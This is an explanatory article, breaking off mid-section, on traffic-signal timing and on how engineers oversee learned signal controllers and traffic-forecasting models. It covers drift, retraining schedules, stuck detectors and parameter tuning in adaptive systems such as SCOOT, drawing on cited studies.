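# Human oversight of learned traffic-control systems: why retraining, parameter tuning and validation still depend on experts

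## How traffic signals and forecasts work, and where learning enters

Traffic-control systems divide road space among vehicles and pedestrians whose paths cross. In cities they do this mainly with traffic signals. On busy freeways, road agencies also post speed limits that change with conditions, and control centres use forecasts to prepare for congestion. For most of their history, these systems have followed rules and timetables that engineers wrote by hand. Some newer programs instead learn their rules from traffic data or by trial and error in a simulator. Roads change, sensors fail and new people start using a junction, so someone has to keep checking that the learned rule still suits the street. Human oversight here means people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop such a system, and the work of doing so.

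### One junction and a 90-second cycle

Suppose that Main Street, running east and west, meets Cross Street at right angles. Both carry traffic at 35 miles per hour and both are 70 feet wide. A phase is a unit of signal time that serves one or more compatible movements, such as the two streams going straight along Main Street. FHWA, the US Federal Highway Administration, counts the yellow and the short red after it as parts of the phase, along with the green. A cycle is one complete run through the phases, and a split is the part of the cycle that a phase receives. With a 90-second cycle the junction might run like this, in seconds:

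| Phase | Split | Green | Yellow | Red clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Street, left turns | 14 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Main Street, straight on | 34 | 28.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Cross Street, left turns | 14 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Cross Street, straight on | 28 | 22.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Whole cycle | 90 | 68.4 | 14.4 | 7.2 |

The yellow and the red clearance make up the clearance time. Their lengths come from simple physics and some assumptions about drivers. FHWA's 2008 *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced, sets the yellow to the time a car at full speed takes to cover its stopping distance, so that a driver too close to stop can still reach the junction before the red. With one second to react and ordinary braking, that comes to 3.6 seconds at 35 miles per hour. A 20-foot car then needs about 1.8 seconds more to cross 70 feet of junction.

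Clearance takes 21.6 seconds of every cycle, nearly a quarter. A program trained only to cut delay would be rewarded for shortening it, which is a good reason to keep clearance as a fixed setting that the program cannot change. FHWA credits well-timed yellow intervals with reducing red-light running by 36 to 50 percent. The evidence for the red clearance interval is weaker. In a Minnesota study described in the 2008 manual, crashes fell for about a year after engineers introduced the interval, but the reduction did not last. The manual also reports no consensus on how long the interval should be.

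Minimum green is the shortest green a phase may show. It reduces the risk of rear-end crashes, because drivers who have just started moving do not expect to stop again. FHWA gives typical values of 7 to 15 seconds for a main road like this one and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn, though practice varies widely.

Pedestrians often need more than that. Someone crossing Main Street walks while Cross Street's through traffic has a green light. Seven seconds of "walk" plus 20 seconds to cover 70 feet at 3.5 feet per second makes 27 seconds. That fits the 28-second split only if the agency lets people finish crossing during the yellow and red clearance. An agency that wants them off the road before the yellow would need 32.4 seconds. So local policy may determine the length of this phase regardless of traffic counts.

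The last term, offset, is the delay between the starts of green at neighbouring signals. If the next junction is 1,500 feet to the east, a group of cars leaving Main Street on green reaches it about 29 seconds later, so an engineer may start the green there 29 seconds later too. According to FHWA's *Signal Timing on a Shoestring*, most signal systems define only three settings for coordinating junctions: cycle length, offset and split. Each junction has far more local settings.

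### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

Under fixed-time control, the table above repeats all morning whether or not anyone is waiting. Engineers prepare several such plans from past traffic counts and schedule them by time of day and day of the week. The method is cheap and predictable and needs no detectors. It suits downtown grids where traffic is similar every weekday but wastes green time wherever arrivals are irregular.

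Actuated control follows hand-written rules that use detectors to vary the length of green lights. A car arriving on Cross Street places a "call", or request for service. Once that phase is green, each further car extends it until a long enough gap appears or the green reaches the maximum an engineer has set. If nobody is waiting to turn left, the controller can skip the left-turn phase.

Adaptive control continuously adjusts signal timings to measured or predicted traffic. Familiar examples are SCATS, which originated in Sydney, and the British system SCOOT. Both use detector data and models of traffic flow to change cycle lengths, splits and offsets across a network (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*). Neither needs machine learning to do this. An adaptive system may or may not contain a learned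 controller, meaning one whose decision rule came from training.

Whatever the type of control, detectors measure only a few things directly. National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), the successor to FHWA's handbook, divides them into units in the pavement, such as wire loops, and units above the road, such as cameras and radar. Their basic measurement is whether a vehicle is present in a small zone. This is used to calculate counts and occupancy, the share of time a vehicle is in the zone. Queue length and delay usually have to be estimated.

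The manual's glossary also separates volume, the number of vehicles that pass, from demand, the number whose drivers want to. When Cross Street jams, a detector at the stop line counts only the cars that got through, and a model fitted to those counts will underestimate demand. A broken detector can also make an empty street look busy in the data. It normally sends a continuous call, as FHWA notes, so its phase runs to the maximum in every cycle.

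### The monitor in the cabinet

The roadside cabinet holds the controller and a separate safety device that has several names. The Washington State transport department uses "conflict monitor" and "malfunction management unit" as synonyms in its procedure for staff to test the device (WSDOT, 2024).

*Traffic Signal Program Handbook* (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023) calls the monitor a "watchdog". It measures the voltages on the wires that feed the lamps and the controller's own operating voltages. If Main Street and Cross Street both receive power for a green at the same time, the monitor trips. Relays then disconnect the controller and switch the lights to flashing, usually red in every direction, so that drivers treat the junction as an all-way stop. In Texas, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* allows a mix of flashing yellow and red for routine maintenance, but only red after a malfunction.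 The monitor stays in its fault state until someone resets it.

This arrangement matters for learned control because the monitor works the same way whatever software chose the green lights. A badly trained policy therefore cannot easily send two conflicting streams into the junction together. Newer monitors also detect some clearance faults. Poor timing can go undetected, however, because a controller that keeps Cross Street waiting for six minutes, or runs the wrong plan every Saturday, can still have normal voltages. Finding that kind of failure takes traffic data and someone who knows how traffic on the street should move.

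### Where learning enters

Traffic control uses machine learning mainly in three forms: policies that choose control actions, models that forecast traffic, and language models that draft plans for people to consider.

A policy is a trained rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does. Kwesiga and colleagues trained one for a simulated four-way junction much like the one above. At each decision the program receives the number of vehicles in every lane and the time for which the current greens have been running. It then picks the next pair of phases. Real US controllers let the two directions of a street change separately, so the possible pairs are both left turns, both straight-on streams, or one left turn with the straight-on stream beside it. That makes four pairs per street and eight in all. After the choice, the simulator moves the cars and returns a score, the reward. The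 whole loop fits in one line:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad r_t=-\sum_{v\in V}\frac{d_v^{\,t}}{d_{\max}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the observation at decision $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\pi$ is the policy, which gives each action a probability. The reward $r_t$ is minus the sum of the delays $d_v^{\,t}$ of all vehicles $V$ approaching the junction, each divided by a large reference delay $d_{\max}$ of 300 seconds. The factor $\gamma$, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that maximizes this average. The method makes actions more probable when they turn out better than expected, and it limits how much each update can change the policy.

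The reward contains choices that are easy to miss. Because it sums waiting time over vehicles, one driver held for 300 seconds counts exactly as much as ten drivers held for 30 seconds each, and pedestrians' waiting time isn't counted.

Kwesiga and colleagues report 11 to 32 percent less average delay, depending on the movement, than under well-tuned actuated control. This is a fairer comparison than in many earlier studies, which tested their policies only against fixed-time plans. As a simple safety guard, a fixed rule blocked any pair of phases that would break the minimum greens or clearance times. But the junction was imaginary and had no right turns, and the simulator's drivers kept their default behaviour. The policy also received a vehicle count for every lane, which requires video detection or data from connected cars. The result is good evidence that the method can find better timings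 under those conditions, but much weaker evidence that it would do so on a particular street.

The same loop can set freeway speed limits. The observations are speeds and occupancies along the road, the action is a limit for each overhead sign, and the reward might combine travel time with a penalty for sudden slowdowns.

A forecasting model takes recent detector readings, say the past hour in five-minute steps, and estimates flow or speed 15 minutes ahead. It changes nothing on the road by itself. Developers fit it by reducing the gap between its estimates and what the detectors later recorded. Forecasts are comparatively easy to supervise because software can check each one against the detector readings 15 minutes later and log the error. A signal-control policy is harder to check because if it gives Main Street 40 seconds of green, nobody observes the delay that 30 seconds would have produced.

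A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can propose a timing plan from a written description of the junction, its traffic counts and the agency's rules. It can write the plan in the same format as the table above, so an engineer can read it before anyone loads it into a controller. Simple software can check that the splits add up to 90 seconds and that pedestrians get their 27 seconds. It is harder to check whether the plan suits the street, and a neat table is not evidence that it does.

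### Who does the work, and what the work is

The signal engineer designs and adjusts the timings and is responsible for them. In the United States, FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the national standard for signs, markings and signals, reserves "engineering judgment" for a professional engineer with traffic expertise or someone working under one. The operator watches the network from a traffic management centre and responds to incidents. After a crash, for example, an operator in some areas can switch signals to a different plan, according to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a primer from the Kansas City region's planning council.

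The vendor sells and often maintains the equipment and software. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* advises agencies to include on-site staff training in the purchase contract. The model developer, who may work for the vendor, a university or the agency, decides what a learned system observes, what its reward contains and which traffic it trains on. These roles can overlap, and in a small agency one person may be both engineer and operator. Even so, knowledge tends to stay divided between the developer, who knows what traffic the policy was trained on, and the engineer, who is more likely to know that a school is about to open nearby.

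These people do four kinds of work that are easy to confuse. One is parameter tuning, which changes a controller's settings without retraining it. Suppose a home for elderly people opens beside the junction, which FHWA lists as a reason for retiming. The engineer lowers the assumed walking speed from 3.5 to 3 feet per second, so crossing Main Street now needs a little over 30 seconds instead of 27. The engineer then lengthens Cross Street's straight-on phase from 28 seconds to 31 and shortens Main Street's from 34 to 31, which keeps the cycle at 90 seconds.

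Retraining refits all or part of a model on newer or different data. If a supermarket opens and many drivers who used to go straight now turn left, the developer may run the training again with the new pattern of trips. The need to retrain depends on how varied the original training was. The policy that Kwesiga and colleagues trained on a single pattern of trips handled similar patterns but did worse on very different ones, while a policy trained on diverse patterns continued to outperform actuated control. Conditions other than traffic can also change from what a model learned.

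Calibration adjusts a simulator or a sensor until its output matches measurements. At this junction, the simulator might release a queued car every 2.0 seconds when the light turns green, while the interval measured with a stopwatch at the kerb is 2.3 seconds. The developer then adjusts the simulated drivers until the two figures agree. Otherwise, the simulator would overestimate how many cars get through during each green light, and a policy trained in it would time real signals based on that overestimate.

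Validation means gathering evidence that the system achieves its purpose under the conditions in which it is used. An engineer might record drivers' and pedestrians' waiting times for some weeks before and after the new controller takes over, at the same hours and in similar weather. FHWA asks for a more modest check after every timing change, learned or not, in which someone watches the junction in operation and then records what was changed.

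## Drift and retraining

A learned controller or forecasting model reflects traffic in the months when its training data was collected. Drift is a later change in traffic, roads or sensors that makes what the model learned less accurate. Software engineers call this concept drift. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* that it does damage because learning algorithms are designed on the assumption that the data in use will resemble the training data.

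Retraining is the standard response to drift. It corrects some kinds of drift and makes others worse, so an agency needs to know why conditions have changed as well as detect the change.

### Five sources of drift

Drift can come from changed demand, changed roads, failing or replaced sensors, changed driver behaviour, or changed policy goals. A new policy goal stretches the definition, since the traffic may be just as it was, but it leaves a trained model equally out of date. A formal description of signal control helps to separate the five. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, use one that comes down to this:

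$$o_t=O(s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad r_t=R(s_t,a_t)$$

$s_t$ is the true state of the traffic at time $t$, which no controller observes in full. The controller receives an observation $o_t$ through the observation function $O$ and takes an action $a_t$. $P$ gives the probabilities of what the traffic does next, and $R$ is the reward. New demand, new roads and new driving habits all change $P$. A faulty sensor changes $O$ but not $P$, and a new policy goal changes $R$.

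The system's own data contain only observations and actions, so a change in $P$ can produce the same data as a change in $O$, and a change in $R$ may not appear in the data at all.

| Source | Example | What the system's own data can show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | A supermarket opens and left turns double | Higher counts in the turning lane, up to its capacity | Retrain on the new pattern |
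| Roads | Roadworks close a lane, or a bypass opens | Counts that fall or move, without the reason or the end date | Correct the simulator's road map and retrain, or use a temporary plan |
| Sensors | A wire loop sticks, or a new camera counts differently | An abrupt or implausible change at one detector | Repair or calibrate the sensor and leave the bad days out of the training data |
| Driver behaviour | Drivers start more slowly on green | Longer gaps between departing cars, if the detector records each car | Recalibrate the simulated drivers, then retrain |
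| Policy goals | The council puts buses first | Nothing | Change the reward, then retrain |

A change in demand is the easiest kind of drift to notice, at least until the lane is full. Changes to roads and changes to sensors are easy to confuse, even with decades of records. *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* (Yin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) lists the freeway sensors in nine Californian districts by year, with the oldest list dating from 1999. Sensors appear and disappear between years, but the lists do not give the cause. When a sensor appears, the state may have just installed it, or it may already have existed but had no records on the day the researchers used for the earlier list. The researchers also did not verify that a sensor number always refers to the same place on the road.

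Detectors capture driver behaviour only partly. If cars leave a queue every 2.3 seconds instead of every 2.0, a detector that records each car can show the change, but a five-minute total looks much the same as it would if demand were slightly lower. Loops in the road do not measure pedestrians, and a push button records that someone wants to cross but not how fast they walk.

### Changed demand at a simulated junction

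Kwesiga and colleagues cut delay by 11 to 32 percent at a simulated junction, but they tested the policy on the same pattern of trips it was trained on, which is the easiest case. Even then, the gains were uneven. Compared with actuated control, delay fell by 11 to 14 percent for straight-on traffic on the main street and by about 30 percent for straight-on traffic on the side street.

The rest of the experiment is about drift in demand. The researchers described demand by origin-destination patterns, which list how many vehicles an hour travel from each arm of the junction to each other arm. They trained one policy on pattern A and another on patterns A, B and C, and kept patterns D, E and F for testing. They measured the distance between two patterns as 1 minus an index borrowed from image comparison, which equals 1 when the patterns are identical. The distance from A is 0.216 for E, 0.455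 for F and 0.603 for D.

On pattern E, both policies beat actuated control for most movements. On pattern D, the policy trained on one pattern did worse than actuated control for eastbound left-turn and through traffic. The policy trained on three patterns still did better than actuated control for most movements, including the busiest. It did slightly worse for the northbound and southbound left turns, which carried only 60 vehicles an hour each. Kwesiga and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which gives little weight to movements with few vehicles. More training data would not remove that loss, so an engineer would have to decide whether it is acceptable.

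The test was demanding because Kwesiga and colleagues re-optimized the actuated timings for every test pattern with Synchro, a signal-timing program, but left the policies unchanged. On pattern D, they therefore compared an ageing policy with conventional signals just retimed for the new traffic. They did not test actuated signals without retiming, which would be the realistic alternative at a junction that engineers seldom revisit.

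Broad training looks like a good substitute for some later retraining, and it took little simulation time. The policy trained on three patterns needed about 1,250 simulated hours to settle, against fewer than 500 for the other policy. However, pattern B lies 0.349 from D, so the broader training set contained an example much closer to the new traffic than A was. We can't tell from this result how the policy would cope with demand far from everything in its training. Someone therefore has to list plausible changes beforehand, such as a new school, a stadium or a closed bridge, and local knowledge helps.

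Only demand changed in these tests. The layout, the simulated drivers and the perfect vehicle counts stayed the same, and Kwesiga and colleagues left sensor failures to future work. They also kept traffic between about half the junction's capacity and slightly above capacity, because outside that range the minimum and maximum green times leave little room for any controller to adjust the signals.

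### Crashes and blocked lanes

A crash changes traffic within minutes and is usually over before anyone could retrain a model. Nguyen and colleagues built a simulation framework to test learned controllers under such incidents. They compared four types of learned controller against simple rules on an artificial grid and on four networks modelled on Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany. Each simulated hour of the incident runs had two random blockages. Drivers slowed to about 8 kilometres per hour near a blockage, changed lanes early and sometimes took another route once they knew about it. The researchers assumed those settings because they had no measurements of how drivers learn of incidents.

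The table gives average travel times in seconds for four of the five networks, with the best simple rule and the best learned controller in each condition.

| Network | Simple rule, normal traffic | Learned, normal traffic | Simple rule, incidents | Learned, incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 16 junctions | 145 | 146 | 161 | 187 |
| Cologne, 3 junctions | 76 | 88 | 117 | 127 |
| Cologne, 8 junctions | 85 | 86 | 93 | 102 |
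| Ingolstadt, 21 junctions | 295 | 243 | 309 | 263 |

In the first three networks, a simple rule performed at least as well as the learned controllers in normal traffic and clearly better during incidents. The best rule in the grid and the larger Cologne network was "greedy", which gave green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles. In the small Cologne network, it was an ordinary fixed-time plan. The figures overstate the learned controllers' performance because they come from each controller's best stretch of training, and the controllers in the last column had already been trained on incidents. In the large Ingolstadt network, however, the learned controllers kept an advantage, with travel times during incidents 15 percent shorter than under the best rule.

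In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the trained policies and tested them on new runs. Across the networks, policies trained on normal traffic often did better during incidents than policies trained on incidents. In the Ingolstadt incident tests, one type of controller, in which every junction learns independently, took 11 percent longer than in its training if it had trained on normal traffic, and 50 percent longer if it had trained on incidents. The order reversed in the grid, where the increases were 61 percent after normal training and 7 percent after incident training.

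Nguyen and colleagues suggest that incident training made the policies fit particular blockages too closely. Kwesiga and colleagues, however, found that varied training helped. This may be because a changed pattern of trips shows directly in the vehicle counts for each lane, whereas a queue behind a crash can look like any other queue. Nguyen and colleagues say that exposure to incidents did not help without explicit information that an incident was under way. An operator watching a camera often has that information.

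The researchers also let training continue after incidents began, which is the closest of these experiments to continual updating on the street. In the grid, average travel time under the independent controller jumped from about 150 seconds to nearly 400, then fell gradually but stayed erratic. Two other controllers had smaller jumps, of about 60 and 25 seconds, but got worse with further training. One of those two, which places regional "managers" above the individual junctions, did adapt in the Ingolstadt network, where its average travel time settled at 303 seconds, compared with 334 for the greedy rule.

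That success came within 1,400 further hours of simulated traffic, or 58 days of round-the-clock operation. A crash would be cleared long before then. For a lasting change, 58 days of trial and error is acceptable in a simulator but hard to justify on a public road. Three of the four designs date from 2019 and 2020, so newer ones may adapt faster, but they would face the same problem of experimenting on real drivers.

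### Scheduled, triggered and continual updating

When changes are slower, the agency has time to retrain the model and must choose when to do so. Under scheduled retraining, staff or software refit the model at fixed intervals, such as monthly or yearly. Under triggered retraining, a program called a drift detector compares recent data with older data and flags the model for retraining when they differ enough. Under continual updating, the model adjusts in small steps as data arrive, without a full refit.

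A developer also has to choose whether to retrain on all the data collected so far or only on a recent window. Using all the data keeps rare events, such as a snowstorm three winters ago, while using a recent window drops conditions that no longer exist.

A schedule is simple and lets staff plan the checks that follow each retraining. But if a new shopping centre opens the week after an annual update, the model will not reflect the change in traffic until the next one. Triggered retraining should react sooner and avoid needless work. Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the Unknown*, compared the two approaches at the bank ING, where a model forecasts the load on computer servers two weeks ahead. Like traffic data, server load data are a long series of readings with daily and weekly rhythms, gaps and sudden shifts.

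The researchers used 16 series of readings from eight machines, covering about nine months. Their drift detector summarizes each series by eight statistical features, among them its variance, its skewness and how strongly each reading resembles earlier ones. It does this for an eight-week reference period and for the latest two weeks. If $f_{\text{ref}}$ and $f_{\text{now}}$ are the two lists of features, the distance between them is

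$$d=1-\frac{f_{\text{ref}}\cdot f_{\text{now}}}{\lVert f_{\text{ref}}\rVert\,\lVert f_{\text{now}}\rVert}$$

The distance is zero when the features are in the same proportions to one another. The detector keeps a moving average of these distances, weighted toward recent ones, and signals drift when the average changes significantly.

Using the detector instead of retraining monthly cut the number of retrainings by 50 to 67 percent. Forecasts improved for seven of the 16 series, stayed level for one and got worse for eight. Most differences were between 4 percent worse and 7 percent better. The exception was a machine whose load changed suddenly and briefly, where errors rose by 6 percent for processor use and 19 percent for memory. After each alarm the detector has to gather a new reference period, during which it can miss further changes. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues therefore recommend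 keeping scheduled retraining for series with short, sudden changes. Traffic often changes this way, for example during festivals, school holidays or three weeks of roadworks.

Triggered retraining also saves energy. In experiments on software that predicts failures in data centres, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that it used up to 40 percent less energy than retraining on a fixed schedule. The saving depends on a reliable detector, because an oversensitive one triggers unnecessary retraining. Retraining on only recent data used up to 25 percent less energy than retraining on all the data.

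Drift is easier to detect in traffic forecasting than in failure prediction. A growing forecast error can itself signal drift, whereas an engineer may have to investigate the cause of a predicted failure to learn whether it was real. For a signal-control policy, the nearest equivalent to forecast error is measured delay, which may rise because of drift, rain or more cars.

Continual updating reacts fastest but is the hardest to supervise, because there is never a finished version to test and approve. The team at the bank ruled it out, partly because gaps in the data disrupt it. They also delayed triggered retraining until the end of the week, so that a data scientist would be available to check the new model before it went into use. According to the energy study, continual learning also makes it difficult to feed experts' corrections into a model. Batch training makes this easier, and some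 developers build expert judgement into the data from the start, as with the expert-labelled examples for the signal-control model Traffic-R1.

### Twenty-four years of freeway forecasts

Yin and colleagues provide the longest test of how updating models affects traffic forecasts. Their data come from PeMS, California's archive of freeway detector readings. Their most detailed results cover District 4, the San Francisco Bay Area, from 2002 to 2025. Each model uses the past hour of five-minute vehicle counts to forecast the next hour at every sensor. The error is the average gap between forecast and recorded count, in vehicles per sensor per five minutes.

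| Method | Error, first 15 minutes | Error, full hour |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on 2002 and never updated | 38.87 | 42.10 |
| No model: repeat the latest count | 19.35 | 27.75 |
| New model trained from scratch each year | 17.06 | 22.08 |
| The same, with live corrections during use | 17.02 | 21.96 |
| Last year's model trained further each year | 16.68 | 21.39 |

The method in the bottom row updates once a year, starting from the previous year's model instead of from scratch. Yin and colleagues label it "online", although that word suggests a model that learns continuously from passing traffic.

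An agency that installed the model in 2002 and never updated it would, on average, have made better predictions by assuming that the next hour would look like the last five minutes. But District 4 is an unfavourable case, because its list of sensors grew from 1,266 to 4,110 and the data for 2002 were thin. Only 16 percent of the possible test comparisons for that year had usable readings.

Results were very different in other districts. In District 12, Orange County, the number of sensors grew by 45 percent, and over a full hour the old model's error was 25 percent higher than that of a model retrained each year. In District 10, which began with 45 sensors and ended with 1,396, the old model's error was five times that of the retrained one. Sensor growth probably explains much of the difference, although the experiment did not isolate its effect. These results don't support a general rule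 about how long a traffic model stays accurate.

Continuing to train last year's model worked better than retraining from scratch in all nine districts. The gain was modest, between 0.3 and 0.7 vehicles over the full hour, but it appeared in every repetition. Running all 24 years for District 4 took 46 minutes on one type of Nvidia processor, compared with 104 minutes for retraining from scratch. An annual update therefore takes about two minutes, or four from scratch, so computing time is no reason to skip it at this scale. The main effort is in preparing the data and checking the result.

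Live correction barely helped, lowering the 15-minute error from 17.06 to 17.02. With this method, software adjusts the forecasts during use, each time the readings for a full forecast hour have come in. There was little to correct in the test, however, because each year's task covers only 31 days. Roughly the first 19 are for training and the last six for testing, so traffic had less than two weeks to drift. The benchmark therefore provides a lot of evidence about yearly updates but very little about whether a model from January still works in October. To find that out, an agency has to keep its own log of errors.

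Automatic updating also depends on records that people keep. The models use sensor locations to identify each sensor's neighbours. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment for the continued model using only location records that existed at the start of each year, leaving sensors without a known location unconnected. The full-hour error rose by 2.7 percent overall and by 11.4 percent for new sensors. Ordinary lapses in record-keeping would probably raise the error less, because the experiment used only four sets of location records, which omitted many sensors that a complete archive would have included.

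### Forgetting, and which sensors to update

Another method in the same benchmark trained each year only on sensors that were not on the previous year's list. Its 15-minute error on those sensors was 13.78, slightly better than the 13.85 from training on all sensors. Across the whole network, its error was 19.10, against 16.68. The model may have lost what it had learned about the older sensors, or their traffic may have changed while it received no new examples from them, but the overall errors don't show which.

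The loss of earlier knowledge through later training is called forgetting. Wu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *CoMemNet*, measure it for a model that trains on one year after another:

$$F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(R_{T,j}-\min_{j\le i\le T}R_{i,j}\Big)$$

$R_{i,j}$ is the error on the test data of year $j$ after training up to year $i$, and $T$ is the final year. For each earlier year, the formula calculates how much worse the final model does on that year's data than the best version did, and $F$ is the average of these differences.

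CoMemNet is a forecasting model designed to keep up with a growing network without retraining on every sensor. It selects the sensors to update in four steps:

1. The software keeps two copies of the model. The fast copy trains on the new year's data. The slow copy follows it, keeping 99 percent of its own settings at each step and taking 1 percent from the fast copy.
2. It passes the current readings of each existing sensor through both copies and sorts the resulting internal values into two histograms.
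3. It scores each sensor by how far apart the two histograms are. If $P_{\text{fast}}(z_i)$ and $P_{\text{slow}}(z_i)$ are the shares of values up to level $z_i$, the score is
$$d=\sum_i\big|P_{\text{fast}}(z_i)-P_{\text{slow}}(z_i)\big|\,(z_{i+1}-z_i)$$
This is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one histogram would have to move, and how far, to match the other.
4. It picks the 3 to 5 percent of existing sensors with the highest scores, adds every new sensor, and can include their neighbours as well.

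On a Californian dataset that grew from 655 to 871 sensors between 2011 and 2017, CoMemNet updated 192 sensors in the last year, a little over a fifth of the total. Its average error over the full hour was 13.57 vehicles. Retraining the same model on all sensors each year gave an error of 13.00, updating only the new sensors gave 14.65, and never updating gave 35.81. CoMemNet therefore kept most of the benefit of full retraining while updating far fewer sensors. Full retraining was also the most accurate on the two other datasets, by 0.4 and 1.2 vehicles.

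CoMemNet also carries a compact memory of earlier years into each update. The memory made current forecasts more accurate but did not reduce forgetting: $F$ was 24.0 vehicles with the memory module and 22.4 without it. Wu and colleagues say they do not claim a general solution.

Forgetting matters when a forecasting model loses traffic patterns that are likely to return. The model can safely lose the traffic of 2011, but it will need the patterns for school terms, which return every autumn, and for a bridge that reopens after repairs. An engineer who knows the bridge's reopening date can keep the old version of the model and restore it that morning, which is simpler than relying on the current version to have retained the pattern.

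The CoMemNet score also does not distinguish between the possible causes of a change in a sensor's readings. Wu and colleagues found that it rises with changes in a sensor's average flow (a correlation of 0.64) and in its variability (0.57), but has almost no relation to changes in the network of neighbouring sensors. Broken sensors had little chance to cause trouble, since for two of the three datasets the researchers had excluded any sensor with 10 percent or more of its data missing. When they tested a finished model with a fifth of the sensors missing, its error rose only from 15.3 to 15.6. However, false readings that look valid are more dangerous than missing ones, because the software can recognize a gap in the data.

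### A stuck detector

Suppose that a side road needs 8 seconds of green in each 90-second cycle, and that the engineer has set a maximum of 30. One night the wire loop at its stop line sticks in the "occupied" position. Its continuous call now holds the green at the full 30 seconds in every cycle. The wasted green in an hour is

$$(30-8)\times\frac{3600}{90}=22\times 40=880\ \text{seconds}$$

That is nearly 15 minutes. If cars are queued on the main road and one leaves every 2.3 seconds, about 380 more per lane could have passed through in the lost time.

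Until the model is retrained, this is an ordinary maintenance fault that ends when the loop is repaired. Retraining makes the error outlast the repair. The new training data show the side road as occupied all day and all night, so a forecasting model fitted to them predicts constant occupancy even when the road is empty. The automatic error check will not reveal the problem, because the forecasts match the stuck loop's readings. The recorded error at that detector falls to almost nothing, and the retrained model appears to have improved by the usual measure.

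A controller can learn the same mistake from its simulator. If the developer estimates demand from the faulty readings, the simulator sends a steady flow of nonexistent cars down the side road, and the policy learns to give them green time. After the repair, a policy that uses live vehicle counts may recover quickly, but one that relies on typical traffic for the time of day will keep favouring the side road until someone retrains it on clean data.

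The more often a model is updated, the sooner it learns from a broken sensor's false readings. Continual updating starts to absorb them within hours, while a monthly schedule leaves some time for a technician to find the fault first. A drift detector may react to the jump in occupancy and prompt retraining on the faulty data. A ranking like CoMemNet's could put the broken sensor near the top for updating, since its readings have changed more than any other sensor's.

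A simple rule can catch this fault. A loop that is stuck on registers constant presence but no new arrivals, so its occupancy is 100 percent and its count is zero. If that lasts for hours in the middle of the night, software can flag the loop, drop its readings from the training data and give the side road a preset green until a technician comes. Nguyen and colleagues review an earlier design, published by Jiang and others in 2024, that applies the same idea by switching from the learned policy to a fixed cycle when the observations are poor. At the bank, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues likewise advise checking for missing data alongside the drift detector, so that a gap in the readings is not mistaken for a real change.

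Other faults are harder to catch by rule. A van parked over the loop produces the same readings as a stuck loop, but the remedy is to have the van moved. Wind may turn a camera a few degrees so that it counts main-road cars as side-road cars. Its counts still rise and fall through the day like genuine traffic, so someone has to compare them with another sensor or with the street itself to find the fault.

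### How much judgement software can replace

In forecasting, there is a strong case for letting software handle drift. Yin and colleagues fixed every setting before the main runs, then updated their models yearly over 24 years of Bay Area traffic data without an engineer adjusting anything between updates. The updated models remained much more accurate than the simple alternative. An agency could add a rule for stuck detectors and another that rejects any new model that does worse on recent, checked data. It would then need an expert only for occasional audits.

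But people had done important work on the data before those runs began. The archive for District 4 starts in 2001, and the researchers left that year out because the first 31 days contained only zeros. A model trained on them would have learned that the freeways around San Francisco were empty. Earlier processing had also filled gaps with zeros or later readings, so the researchers went back to the daily records and marked which values were observed and which were missing. Some of the published counts may still be the archive's own estimates of missing values. Such checks run automatically once written, but someone first had to suspect that the zeros were not real counts.

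People also choose how sensitive the software is, through settings such as the eight-week reference period at the bank and the 3 to 5 percent of sensors updated in CoMemNet. Wu and colleagues say the right share depends on where the system is used. Updating more sensors generally improved current forecasts, but it took more computation and caused more disruption to what the model had already learned. An agency might set such values once and review them every few years, which is far less work than watching each junction.

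Signal control is a harder case for automation because a bad update affects drivers immediately, and continued training made two of the three controllers in the grid experiment worse. It makes sense for software to detect the change and prepare a new policy, and for a person to decide whether to deploy it. Broad training of the kind Kwesiga and colleagues tested would make those decisions less frequent.

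The hardest part to automate is the diagnosis. A new supermarket, a closed lane and a faulty loop can all raise occupancy on the same approach, and each needs a different response. The facts that separate them are usually outside the traffic data, in a building permit, a roadworks schedule or a maintenance ticket. Engineers have an advantage because they have access to those facts, but it may not last. Current language models can read permits and tickets and examine camera images, so software could take over much of the diagnosis if agencies connected it to their records. None of these studies tried that or measured how often engineers get the diagnosis right, so they give no reason to assume that a busy engineer with 200 junctions would do better than software.

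Better access to data would not settle policy goals. If a council decides that nobody should wait more than a minute to cross Main Street, software can draft a new reward function from that decision, but someone with authority still has to decide how much extra delay for drivers is acceptable to meet the limit.

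## Parameter tuning and the choices behind it

Engineers can often correct a controller by changing its settings, without retraining it. Even an adaptive system with no learned parts depends on this work, because it calculates timings from numbers that people have entered. Some of those numbers describe the street, such as how quickly a queue moves off when the light turns green, and engineers can check them with a stopwatch. Others affect who waits, and no measurement can show how long pedestrians should wait for the benefit of drivers.

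### What people set in SCOOT and SCATS

SCOOT works by predicting queues, as its developers Hunt, Robertson and colleagues explain in *SCOOT* (1981). A detector at the far end of each street records approaching cars. The computer uses the usual driving time to estimate when they will reach the stop line, and places cars that arrive on red in a queue. On green it removes them at the saturation flow, the rate at which a queue moves off. It then tests slightly earlier and later timings in this model and uses the best ones. According to the British government's Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), each step changes a split by 1 to 4 seconds, an offset by 4, and a cycle by 4, 8 or 16.

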